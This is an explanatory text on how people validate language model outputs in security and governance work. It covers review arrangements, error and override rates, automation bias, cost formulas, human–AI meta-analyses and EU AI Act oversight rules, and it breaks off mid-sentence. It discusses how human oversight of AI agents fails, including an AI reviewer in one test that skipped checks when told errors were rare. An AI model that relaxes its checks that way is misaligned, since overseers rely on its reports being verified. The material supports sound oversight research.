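# Human validation of language model outputs in security and governance work

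## What it means for a person to validate the output of a language model

Large language models are computer programs that take in text and produce text, such as answers, summaries, computer code and commands. Organisations use them in security work, such as sorting warnings of possible break-ins, and in governance work, such as showing that a company follows laws, standards and its own policies. Because the models make mistakes, many organisations require a person, called the reviewer, to check the output, which is what the model produces for use. The reviewer validates an output by comparing it with something outside it, such as the log, code or contract it describes, and then accepting, changing or rejecting it.

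Aalto University's *Human Oversight and Appropriate Automation*, a course text on building systems with language models, distinguishes review, which checks quality, from approval, which keeps authority with a person. People often use the two words interchangeably, but an organisation can easily have one without the other. A manager who signs a policy without reading it, for example, has approved it but not reviewed it.

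### What the model produces

In a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems and investigates alerts, the model's output is usually a verdict. For example, when an employee reports a suspicious email, the model reads the message and its links and returns a verdict such as "harmless: invoice from a known supplier".

A vulnerability report describes a flaw in software that an attacker could use. For example, a report might state that a login page passes whatever a visitor types straight to the database, name the file and line, and rate the flaw as severe.

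An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps using tools such as a command line, and its outputs include proposed actions. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives an example from CodeBuddy, a coding agent built by the Chinese company Tencent. The agent proposes a one-line command that copies a whole database, compresses the copy and saves it under the day's date. It adds a plain-language explanation, including an assurance that the original database will not change, but this explanation is also an output and can be wrong.

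In compliance work, the model matches documents to each other. For example, it might compare a company's control ("managers review staff access every quarter") with a regulation that requires "regular" access reviews, and mark the requirement as met.

### What the model and the person each bring

The obvious reasons to automate this work are speed and volume. IMDA's framework includes a case study of Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company whose system answers security and compliance questionnaires by searching old questionnaires, policies and a folder of evidence. At a large financial institution in Hong Kong, the system cut a task of more than 100 hours to 15 minutes, though that figure comes from one deployment and doesn't measure accuracy. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), gives consistency as another reason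 a company might automate decisions. But a system that treats every invoice email alike will also repeat the same mistake on all of them.

Organisations want the person to contribute context, accountability and knowledge of the organisation. Suppose the company in the email example dropped that supplier after a dispute in the spring. Nothing in the message reveals this, but an analyst who remembers the dispute will know at once that the invoice is odd. The person also provides accountability, because a model cannot answer to a customer or a court. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) argue in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* that the organisation remains responsible even after a reviewer approves the output.

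This division of labour often fails. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), lists among the flawed assumptions about human oversight the idea that machines can take the structured, rule-based work, people can take ambiguity and nuance, and the two will fit together. Its example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had software adjust the aircraft's stabiliser and left unusual situations to the pilots. The pilots had too little information and training about the software, and in emergencies they hesitated or struggled to override it. Two fatal crashes followed, in 2018 and 2019. Reviewing an email queue is very different from flying an aircraft, but the same difficulty arises, because the analyst can't use what they remember about the supplier if the screen shows only the word "harmless" and a button.

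### In the loop, on the loop, over the loop

Organisations place the person in one of three positions, and the invoice email comes out differently in each.

With a **human in the loop**, an output takes effect only after a person accepts it. For example, a model's verdict that an email is "harmless" waits in a queue until an analyst reviews it. The analyst opens the email, recognises the supplier's name, changes the verdict to "malicious" and blocks the sender. Every other email waits in the same queue, including the hundreds that really are harmless. Darapaneni and colleagues describe this arrangement as the strongest and the slowest, and say it decays into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. Part of the cause is approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from having to approve many routine requests.

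With a **human on the loop**, outputs take effect automatically while a person monitors them and can step in. The system closes the case based on the model's verdict and returns the email to the employee's inbox. An analyst watches a list of closed cases and can reopen any of them. Little harm follows if the analyst spots the supplier's name within a few minutes, but by the afternoon the accounts department may have paid.

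With a **human over the loop**, people set goals and review aggregate results. A security manager decides in advance that the model may close reports about known suppliers, then reads the totals and perhaps a sample of cases once a month. Probably nobody looks at the invoice email. The manager learns of the problem when several such payments form a pattern, and can then change the rule for all later emails. This arrangement works at any volume, but people discover harm to an individual late.

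The names are not standard. The PDPC's framework treats "over the loop" and "on the loop" as one arrangement, and adds "out of the loop" for systems that nobody can override. Sources disagree more sharply about what counts as oversight. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) follows a taxonomy by Baum and Laux in which a person in the loop is part of the process, which yields nothing without them, while a person on the loop stands outside the process and corrects it. Under this taxonomy, only the person on the loop exercises oversight in the full sense, and someone who routinely passes every output provides none. Most guidance uses the word "oversight" more loosely, but the taxonomy identifies a real difference between a required click and an actual check. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language model applications, similarly distinguishes "ceremonial" review,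 which is formal sign-off, from "substantive" review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and the reasoning.

The label "in the loop" also doesn't specify what the person can see. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, points out that someone who approves an agent's general plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of a later command. Someone who approves the plan and someone who approves the command are both "in the loop", but they can stop different errors.

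### Counting the errors

Judging whether a reviewer helps requires counting the model's mistakes separately from the reviewer's. The table uses invented numbers for 1,000 reported emails.

| What the email really was | Model's verdict | Emails | Verdicts the reviewer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious (correct) | 45 | 4 |
| Malicious | Harmless (false negative) | 5 | 2 |
| Harmless | Malicious (false positive) | 95 | 68 |
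| Harmless | Harmless (correct) | 855 | 14 |

A **false negative** is a real problem that the model missed (5 in this example). A **false positive** is a harmless case that the model flagged (95 in this example). The **base rate** is the share of all cases that are real problems, which here is 50 malicious emails in 1,000, or 5%.

This model correctly classifies nine in ten malicious emails and nine in ten harmless ones. Yet about two-thirds of the emails it labels malicious are harmless (95 of 140), because the base rate of malicious email is so low that false alarms outnumber correct detections.

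Two rates measure the reviewer's performance. The **catch rate** is the share of wrong or dangerous outputs that the reviewer stops or corrects. The model produced 100 wrong verdicts and the reviewer corrected 70 of them (2 + 68), so the catch rate is 70%. The **false override rate** is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes or rejects. The reviewer did this to 18 of the 900 correct verdicts (4 + 14), so the false override rate is 2%.

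Even in this small example, a single rate can mislead. Review cuts wrong verdicts from 100 to 48, but it raises missed attacks from 5 to 7, because the reviewer found only 2 of the 5 malicious emails the model had missed and cleared 4 that the model had caught. Whether review is worthwhile here depends on how much harm a missed attack does.

A catch rate of 70% is also well above what at least one study has measured. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a paper on AI-written clinical notes, cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught about a quarter to a third of the errors the researchers had planted. People reviewing security alerts might also miss most errors, but their catch rate can't be estimated from a study of medical messages.

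### Facts to look up and judgements to make

All these rates assume that someone can tell which outputs are wrong. This is easy when an output cites something the reviewer can look up, such as the file and line in a vulnerability report or the article of a regulation in a compliance mapping. Two careful reviewers will nearly always agree on such outputs, and checking them takes less work than writing them did.

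Other parts of the same outputs call for judgement, such as whether a quarterly review of access satisfies a rule that demands "regular" reviews, or whether a flaw in the login page is severe if only staff can reach the page. Competent experts differ on such questions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) notes that long texts and code from language models often have no single correct answer to check against. A reviewer who changes a rating from "severe" to "moderate" may have caught an error, overridden a correct output, or just held a different opinion. The counts in the table cannot be interpreted for such judgements until the organisation sets a standard, such as a written scale or the majority view of several experts. Judgements also depend on preferences. The PDPC's framework describes Suade Labs, a company that sells software for regulatory reporting.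 It normally tuned its model to prefer false positives to false negatives, then found that some customers wanted the reverse.

It is harder to check what an output leaves out than what it says. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI in legal work, observes that a lawyer can look up a made-up citation, but that nothing in a draft points to a relevant case it fails to mention. According to the paper, the only way to find the missing case is to redo the work. That seems a little too strong, because people who know the material do notice some gaps. The physicians in the study by Biro and colleagues caught omissions about as often as errors, though they missed most of the omissions. In security work, someone reading a vulnerability report that lists three flaws can't tell from the report alone that it missed a fourth.

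### Automation bias

Reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as relying too heavily on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It leads to two kinds of error. In an **error of commission**, the person follows wrong advice. For example, the model states that an attacker has taken over an account, and the analyst locks it even though the log on the screen shows the owner working as usual. In an **error of omission**, the person overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it, as with the fourth flaw in the program.

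In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured how often people miss events that an automated aid fails to announce and how often they follow its wrong instructions. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which they had to follow a target, watch gauges and respond to events on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students with the aid knew that it could fail and that their gauges were always right. They still missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without the aid missed 0.18 of the same six. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none.

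Overall, the aid helped. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 events out of 100, compared with 83.68 for those without it. The aid was right most of the time, and the gains from those cases outweighed the losses from its errors. In security, the losses can outweigh the gains, because the few cases that the machine gets wrong may include the one serious attack.

Skitka's students made errors by following their aid even though they underrated it. They guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. Over-trust may therefore not fully explain automation bias, which Singapore's digital ministry, in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, defines as over-trusting a system that has performed reliably in the past. Telling reviewers that a model makes mistakes is unlikely to be enough to prevent the bias.

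Professionals show the effect too, not only students at a simulator. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in the journal *Radiology* in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the size of the effect seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people must answer for their decisions. Figures from a cockpit or a clinic therefore will not transfer directly to a SOC.

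People can also trust a machine too little. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on language models that look for flaws in code, refers to the older distinction between misuse of automation (relying on it too much) and disuse (relying on it too little), which false alarms often cause. Misuse lowers the catch rate, and disuse raises the false override rate. An analyst who has learned that two in three "malicious" verdicts are wrong has good reason to doubt the next one, even though it may be one of the 45 that are right.

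### Bainbridge's irony

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), describes a deeper difficulty. In chemical plants, power stations and flight decks, designers automated whatever they could and left the operator to watch the system and take over when it failed. The better the automation works, the less practice the operator gets. Skills fade without use, so even an experienced operator may become unskilled after years of watching. Yet a takeover usually comes when something is already wrong, and then the operator needs more skill than average.

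Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She also called it "an impossible task" for an operator to judge whether a computer's decisions are good when the company installed the computer because it decides better than the operator.

*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review written three decades after the original argument, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained. Mitchell and colleagues now apply the argument to AI agents, although they describe the evidence for that case as still emerging.

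Bainbridge's analysis fits some kinds of review better than others. Bainbridge's operator had minutes or seconds to act. Someone who checks a vulnerability report can often spend an afternoon running the code to see what happens, and a person can confirm many claims that they would never have found alone. The reviewer of an agent is much closer to the operator in the control room, because agents generate steps faster than anyone can meaningfully read them. Bainbridge's last irony applies to both kinds of review. The most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because the people who watch over them so rarely see anything go wrong or have to intervene.

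## Working out whether a human check will raise accuracy

Whether a human check makes results more accurate depends on three rates: how often the model is wrong, what share of its errors the reviewer corrects, and what share of its correct outputs the reviewer changes to incorrect ones. An organisation can estimate all three from a sample of outputs for which it knows the right answers, then calculate whether the check would raise accuracy.

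### A yes-or-no output

Suppose an output can take only two values, such as "malicious" and "harmless". Changing a wrong verdict then makes it right, and changing a right one makes it wrong. Let *e* be the model's error rate, *c* the reviewer's catch rate and *f* the false override rate. After review, some wrong results are model errors that the reviewer missed, which make up e(1 − c) of all outputs. The others are correct outputs that the reviewer changed, which make up (1 − e)f. Adding them gives:

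error rate after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Without a reviewer, the error rate is *e*. Review therefore helps only when *e*·*c* is greater than (1 − *e*)·*f*, that is, when the reviewer removes more errors than they add. With the rates from the email example (10%, 70% and 2%), the formula gives an error rate after review of 3% + 1.8% = 4.8%, which matches the 48 wrong verdicts left among 1,000 emails.

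That reviewer was fairly good. The next table shows one who catches half of the model's errors and wrongly changes 5% of its correct outputs.

| Model's error rate | Errors the reviewer misses | Errors the reviewer adds | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 4% | 14% |
| 10% | 5% | 4.5% | 9.5% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 4.75% | 7.25% |
| 2% | 1% | 4.9% | 5.9% |

The reviewer behaves the same way in every row, but raises accuracy in the first two and lowers it in the last two. Review raises accuracy only when the model's error rate is above f/(c + f), which here is about 9.1%. A company that tested its review when the model was wrong 10% of the time, and has since bought a better model, may now be paying for a check that almost triples the error rate.

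Rearranging the formula as f + e(1 − c − f) shows why. With this reviewer, the error rate after review is 5% plus 0.45 times the model's error rate, so 5% of results would be wrong even if the model were perfect. For a very accurate model, the false override rate matters more than the catch rate, but organisations that test their reviewers at all tend to look for missed errors.

In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists diagnosed 658 cases from images of lung tissue, once with an image model's prediction on the screen and once without it. The prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings (2.3%), and the pathologists still reached the right diagnosis in 26 of those, a catch rate of 21.7%. Their accuracy with the prediction was 91.7%. The paper does not report a false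 override rate, but these figures imply one of about 7%.

The prediction clearly helped the pathologists, who were right only 83.2% of the time without it. But their error rate with it was 8.3%, compared with 2.3% for the model alone, so as reviewers of the model they made the results less accurate. This doesn't settle whether a hospital should rely on the model alone, because the pathologists were making their own diagnosis with a prediction beside it rather than checking a finished one, and a model's error rate can change with new cases. On a separate task, predicting whether cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, the same model did markedly worse on new patients than in earlier tests.

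The formula also overstates the benefit of review when an output has more than two possible values. If the right risk rating is "medium" and a reviewer changes "low" to "high", the reviewer has noticed the error but not fixed it. For such outputs, the catch rate should count only changes to the right answer.

### The rates change as the model improves

The table holds the reviewer's behaviour fixed, but that behaviour changes with how often reviewers find errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors have serious consequences, cites research showing that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. A more accurate model makes errors rarer, so reviewers are likely to catch a smaller share of them, and the remaining errors also become harder to find.

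Reviewers also have less incentive to check carefully as the model improves. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on what it costs to keep reviewers attentive. Suppose a careful check takes effort that the reviewer values at $1, and the employer pays a bonus for each correct result. If the model is wrong once in ten outputs, a bonus of $10 makes the effort worthwhile, because one check in ten changes the result. If the model is wrong once in a thousand, the bonus has to be $1,000. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) states the general result that, when pay is based on accuracy, the payment needed to sustain any effort grows without limit as the AI improves. The calculation probably exaggerates the bonus needed, because real reviewers also care about their work and their reputation, but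 few employers pay anything for a caught error.

Whether a check raises accuracy also depends on how often the reviewer expects the model to be wrong. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) tested this with an AI reviewer that checked figures in short company briefs against official filings. When the instructions gave the true error rate of 30%, the reviewer checked every brief and no wrong figure got through. When they gave a rate of 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and wrong figures got through in 22.5% of the 40. Every error it missed was in a figure it had not looked up. The test used one AI system with the costs of checking written into its instructions, so it is little direct evidence about people, but it does isolate how expecting fewer errors can lead a reviewer to check less and miss more.

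If the catch rate of the reviewer in the table fell from 50% to 20% while the false override rate stayed at 5%, the model would have to be wrong more than 20% of the time for review to help. But the false override rate may well fall too, because a reviewer who stops checking outputs also stops changing them. If both rates reach zero, the error rate after review equals the model's own. Reviewers of a very good model can therefore either keep overriding it and lower accuracy, or stop overriding it and turn the check into a formality that costs money.

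### Adding the costs

Accuracy counts all errors equally, and in security work they are rarely equal. Let *M* be the cost of a model error that gets through, *W* the cost of a wrong override and *R* the cost of reviewing one output. A check is worth having when

e·c·M is greater than (1 − e)·f·W + R

If a model proposes 1,000 changes to a company's firewall and 20 of them would expose a server to the internet, the reviewer from the table stops 10 of the dangerous changes and wrongly rejects 49 of the 980 good ones. Wrong results rise from 20 to 59, so the check lowers raw accuracy. But if each review costs $4, having an engineer resubmit a rejected good change costs $50, and fixing an exposed server costs $5,000, review avoids $50,000 of damage at a cost of $6,450. Review saves money as long as fixing an exposed server costs more than $645.

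This works because a wrong override does little harm and is reversible. Where rejecting a good output is dangerous, as when a reviewer refuses to isolate a computer that an attacker has taken over, *W* may be as large as *M*, and the advantage disappears.

In the email example, by contrast, review improved accuracy, but it added two missed attacks while removing 54 false alarms. Even if the reviewer worked for free, that trade would be worthwhile only if a missed attack cost less than 27 times as much as a false alarm. Most organisations would put the ratio far higher.

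If the same reviewer checked only the emails that the model called harmless, they would find 2 of the 5 missed attacks and wrongly flag 14 harmless emails. Total errors would rise from 100 to 112, but missed attacks would fall from 5 to 3. A company that cares mainly about attacks should prefer this less accurate result if finding two more attacks justifies reading 860 emails.

Review also takes time, so it is worthwhile only when errors are common enough. In Lijo's example, a reviewer takes an average of five minutes to find an existing error and ten minutes to repair it, while a missed error leads to 600 minutes of lost time. Each minute of review then has roughly a one-in-five chance of finding an existing error, and each error found saves 590 minutes. Checking is therefore worth the time only if more than about 0.85% of outputs contain an error. The model leaves out cases where reviewers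 wrongly override outputs, which would raise the threshold.

However, an organisation can't get its own error rate from a leaderboard. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%, it would have to audit 352 outputs of that kind and find no errors. The costs are often harder to establish than the rates, especially for breaches that have never happened. It's easier to calculate the value of *M* at which the decision changes, as with the $645 above, and then judge whether the real cost is clearly higher or lower.

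### What the pooled experiments show

Few experiments report both a catch rate and a false override rate. Most compare people working with AI to people working without it, and some also measure the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes two results that people often confuse. **Human augmentation** means the person and the AI together do better than the person alone. **Human–AI synergy** means they do better together than either does alone.

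A company that already has a model and is considering adding a reviewer needs the second comparison. The lung pathologists showed clear augmentation and no synergy. A vendor could truthfully report that its tool made experts 8.5 percentage points more accurate, and a buyer could easily miss that the tool was more accurate without the experts.

The largest body of evidence comes from *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis, meaning that it combines the results of many experiments. AI agents search for papers, read them, extract the numbers, and repeat the process as new work appears. The release of 26 October 2026 covers 1,955 effect sizes (measured differences between two ways of working) from 420 papers, all on generative AI.

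The experiments measured different things, such as correct answers, minutes or grades, so the researchers converted each difference to a common scale called Hedges' g. It is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread), with a small correction for experiments that had few participants. A g of 0 means no difference, and by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

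People with AI beat people alone by g = 0.53, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.61. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would do better than about 70% of people without it. Only 171 of the effect sizes, from 54 experiments, included a measurement of the AI alone. In those, the combination did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by g = −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). Under the same assumption, the average combined result would beat only about 36% of the results from the better of the two. Removing eight outlying experiments reduced the difference to g = −0.20.

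The comparison with "the better of the two" is a little harsh, because the higher of two noisy scores tends to be inflated by luck, and an organisation often doesn't know beforehand which of the two is better. Still, the 2024 meta-analysis had already found the same pattern. It pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly on older kinds of AI, and found g = 0.64 for augmentation and g = −0.23 for synergy. Its studies barely overlap with the newer set.

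#### Who is better alone

In the earlier meta-analysis, the effect of combining people with AI depended heavily on which did better alone. When people did, the combination did better than people alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI did, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems covered, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, which is close to having a human in the loop.

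In one of the experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with the AI 69%, four points lower than the AI alone. On the birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. The model's error rate in the formula was 27% for both tasks, so only the reviewers' two rates can explain why adding people lowered accuracy on hotel reviews and raised it by 17 points on birds. To bring the error rate on birds down to 10%, people must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

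In the 2026 data, Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI helped people most on tasks where the AI alone was stronger than the person alone. On those same tasks, adding a person probably makes the result worse than the AI's alone. More tasks will probably fall into this group as models improve, although a model that beats people on a test may not beat them on a particular company's emails.

#### Dividing the work

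In the 2026 analysis, experiments in which people and AI handled different parts of the task showed more augmentation and synergy. In compliance work, the model might find every clause about access reviews in a stack of policies, and a person might then decide whether those clauses satisfy the regulation. The 2024 analysis had suggested the same, but only three of its experiments assigned separate subtasks in advance, and their average gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

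The two analyses differ on explanations. In the 2024 analysis, showing people the AI's explanations made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with greater augmentation, though the paper reports no similar finding for synergy.

#### How far the averages reach

The findings about division of labour and explanations are exploratory. The researchers tested many features one at a time without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. The results also vary widely. An estimated 93% of the variation in augmentation results, and 94% in synergy results, reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance (the I² statistic). An average over such different experiments is a poor forecast for any single SOC.

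The automated extraction adds some uncertainty. The authors checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, and an agent built on a different company's model checked another 30. That agent agreed with 90% of decisions at the first screening and 83% at the full reading, and found no incorrect averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. These checks are encouraging but small. Reported augmentation was also larger in smaller experiments, which can happen when studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The synergy result shows no significant sign of this, although it is based on far fewer experiments.

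A security manager therefore can't tell from the figures whether a particular review will help. The figures do show that it is unsafe to assume so, which is a good reason to measure the model's accuracy alone before deciding.

### Why two sources of judgement can be worse than one

A second opinion can make a person's judgments less accurate, even though the person is free to ignore it. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) investigates why. In the study, 227 professional radiologists estimated the probability of disease from chest X-rays, with or without an AI's estimate and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI, an image classifier, was given only the X-ray. Many of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers judged the estimates against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

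The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet showing them its estimates didn't improve their average performance. Their estimates moved towards the AI's, but they improved when the AI was confident that disease was absent and got worse when it was uncertain, and these effects cancelled out. The clinical history did help, which suggests that people can add something when they know things the model does not. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the experiment with a different measure and also found very little change, from 90.09% accuracy without AI to 90.61% with it. Radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more.

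Agarwal and colleagues traced the failure to two mistakes. The first is **underweighting**. The researchers measured evidence in log odds, a scale on which independent pieces of evidence add up, and estimated how much weight the radiologists gave each source. Someone who combined the two sources perfectly would give each a weight of 1. The radiologists gave their own evidence 0.88 and the AI's only 0.26.

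The second mistake is **double counting**, or treating two estimates as independent when they rest on the same evidence. Suppose a radiologist and an AI each put the odds of disease at 3 to 1 because of a pale patch on an X-ray. Two independent estimates would justify odds of 9 to 1, or 90%. But if both come entirely from the one patch, the AI's estimate adds nothing and the odds should stay at 3 to 1, or 75%. An analyst makes the same mistake when a familiar supplier's name lowers both the analyst's and the model's estimates of risk, and the analyst takes the model's agreement as confirmation.

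A person who only underweights the AI's answer loses some of its benefit, because they move in the right direction but not far enough. Double counting can leave them worse off than if they had never seen the answer. Underweighting can also partly offset double counting. In the X-ray example, giving the AI's opinion about a quarter of its weight lowers the odds from 9:1 to about 4:1, which is still too high but much closer. Training people to trust the model more, without teaching them to notice shared evidence, could therefore make their decisions worse.

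Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, prove a version of this for a simple mathematical model of a worker. When the AI's evidence overlaps heavily with the worker's own, a more capable AI can reduce the accuracy of a worker who counts the shared evidence twice. They also examined data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two language models. Assistance raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but people, like the radiologists, underweighted the AI's information, giving it only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. The stronger model, GPT-4o, would have done better alone. Correcting people's level of trust would have recovered about 2.6 points with GPT-4o and almost nothing with the weaker model. Both models are old, and a stronger one would probably widen the gap. In an experiment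 reported in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people again clung to their first assessment, this time when the AI gave a recommendation in words without a probability.

These findings seem to contradict the evidence of automation bias. The results may differ because of what people did before seeing the machine's answer. The radiologists studied each image closely and formed a firm opinion first. Skitka's students were watching several displays at once and relied on the aid to tell them where to look. An analyst with hundreds of alerts waiting is probably more like the students.

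A shared error can also look like deference to the model. In the pathology trial, the final diagnosis matched the model's wrong prediction 93 times, but in 81 of those cases the same pathologist had been wrong without the model. The same cases are often hard for both people and models, and a reviewer who would make the model's mistake unaided can't catch it.

Because the radiologists combined their own opinions with the AI's so badly, Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should decide each case, assuming that a radiologist's reading costs about $10 and the AI's costs nothing. If missing a disease costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost everything. If a miss is very costly, people should take part in about half of the cases, usually without seeing the AI's estimate. The researchers sorted cases by how confident the AI was, a method covered in a later section. They leave open whether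 the result applies to generative AI. Reviewers may do better there, because a written report gives them more to inspect than a probability.

### When checking takes as long as doing the work

Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that, for many uses of language models, the effort of reviewing the output defeats the purpose of using the model. They write about policing in the United Kingdom, where forces hope that AI will summarise evidence, sort incoming reports and draft assessments, and official guidance relies on a person to check the results.

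Human review can work for narrow AI, meaning a system built for one task. For example, a system might score how closely two faces match, with an error rate that its developers have measured. An officer reviewing the score adds information the system lacks, such as the fact that the suspect was in another city that day, and doesn't redo the comparison.

When a general-purpose model reads statements and summarises them, it does analysis that the police officer would otherwise have done. Relins and Birks argue that, to find an error in the summary, the officer must already know the correct analysis or work it out. An officer who already knows it didn't need the summary, and one who works it out has done the job that the model was supposed to save. An organisation can therefore save more time only by giving up some careful oversight, and vice versa. Relins and Birks call the promise of both incoherent,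 and recommend that police forces pause operational use until better evidence exists.

Checking an answer often takes less work than producing it, contrary to the argument's assumption that the two take about the same. Finding a flaw in a large program may take days, but if the model's report gives the line and an input that triggers the flaw, even a reviewer who couldn't have found it can run that input in a few minutes.

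Lijo reports that experts in GDPval, OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks, took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a result. On these figures, if an expert reviews every output, the work can go at most about 3.6 times as fast, however good the model is. The realistic gain is smaller because some outputs fail. If the expert redid every output that was not rated better than their own work, the work would go only 1.12 times as fast with GPT-5. Careful review can therefore still save time on these tasks, but the speed-up is far smaller than the hundredfold one OpenAI advertised for the model alone.

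Design can further reduce the effort of checking. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who review requests for default judgments, which are court rulings against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. The reviewer has to confirm that the documents meet a list of requirements. The assistant cites the passages that bear on each requirement, so the reviewer spends less time searching but still makes the judgement. On this task, accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points and review time fell by more than a quarter on average, though the time saving was not statistically significant for two of the requirements.

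A second weakness of the argument is that it assumes the reviewer's own analysis is correct, so the model's would add nothing. Experts make mistakes too, and the people identifying birds did better with the AI than either did alone. Where an error would be serious enough, doing two full analyses can make sense even if it saves no time. Hospitals and banks did this with pairs of people long before language models existed. This supports review as a safeguard, but it doesn't help a police force that bought the model to free up officers.

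The reply fails where reviewers have no quick way to check an output. Automated tests don't fully solve this problem for software. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study in which code that passed its tests was frequently still unfit for use, as the tests covered only what someone had thought to measure. Risk assessments are even harder to check, because a reviewer can confirm every fact in one and still have no quick way to tell whether the weight given to each fact is right.

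Even an easy check helps only if people carry it out. Lijo reanalyses an experiment in which management consultants worked on a problem that researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 took 30.9 minutes and were right 70.6% of the time, and a group that also received an overview of how to prompt it was even faster and less accurate. Using the model saved time overall only if someone could later find and undo a wrong answer in less than about 48 minutes. Relins and Birks predict this pattern of faster work with more errors.

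Volume can overwhelm even an efficient check. If a model lets a team produce five times as many reports, and checking each one takes a quarter of the time that writing it did, the team works more hours on checking than it used to on writing. *Flow-by-Flow* gives a similar example, in which applications to an agency triple while better screening halves its error rate. Each decision is more reliable, yet the agency approves 50% more harmful applications than before. MIT Sloan (2026), in a release about a working paper on the economics of advanced AI, warns that output will grow faster than the capacity to verify it unless organisations invest in verification.

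The argument is strongest for summaries, because omissions are hard to check. An officer can trace every sentence of a two-page summary back to a 400-page case file in perhaps half an hour and still not learn that the model left out the only witness who placed the suspect elsewhere. The police force has to have someone read the whole file or accept that it doesn't know what the summary omits.

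## Finding where the law requires a person and who is responsible

The law sometimes requires a human reviewer, whether or not the review improves accuracy. Two European laws matter most. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight of systems used for certain purposes. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs personal data, restricts some decisions about people, depending on how an organisation reaches them. Adding a reviewer can take a decision outside the GDPR's restriction, but it doesn't by itself take a system outside the AI Act.

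### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, applies only to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are products, or safety components of products, that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The rest are systems intended for a use listed in Annex III, which spans eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Only the listed uses count, so much of the AI in those areas is not high-risk.

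The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a system's intended purpose as the only test of whether it falls under Annex III. A company therefore can't avoid the classification by having someone approve every output. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, can claim an exemption if the system does only minor work, such as a narrow procedural task or polishing something a person has already finished. How people use the system can help prove this. But the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to assess things like their behaviour or reliability. Splitting the work among several AI agents doesn't avoid the classification either, because the Commission would assess agents that together serve a high-risk purpose as one system.

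The provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. It can build in the necessary tools, or tell the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) what measures to take. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people in charge of oversight must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

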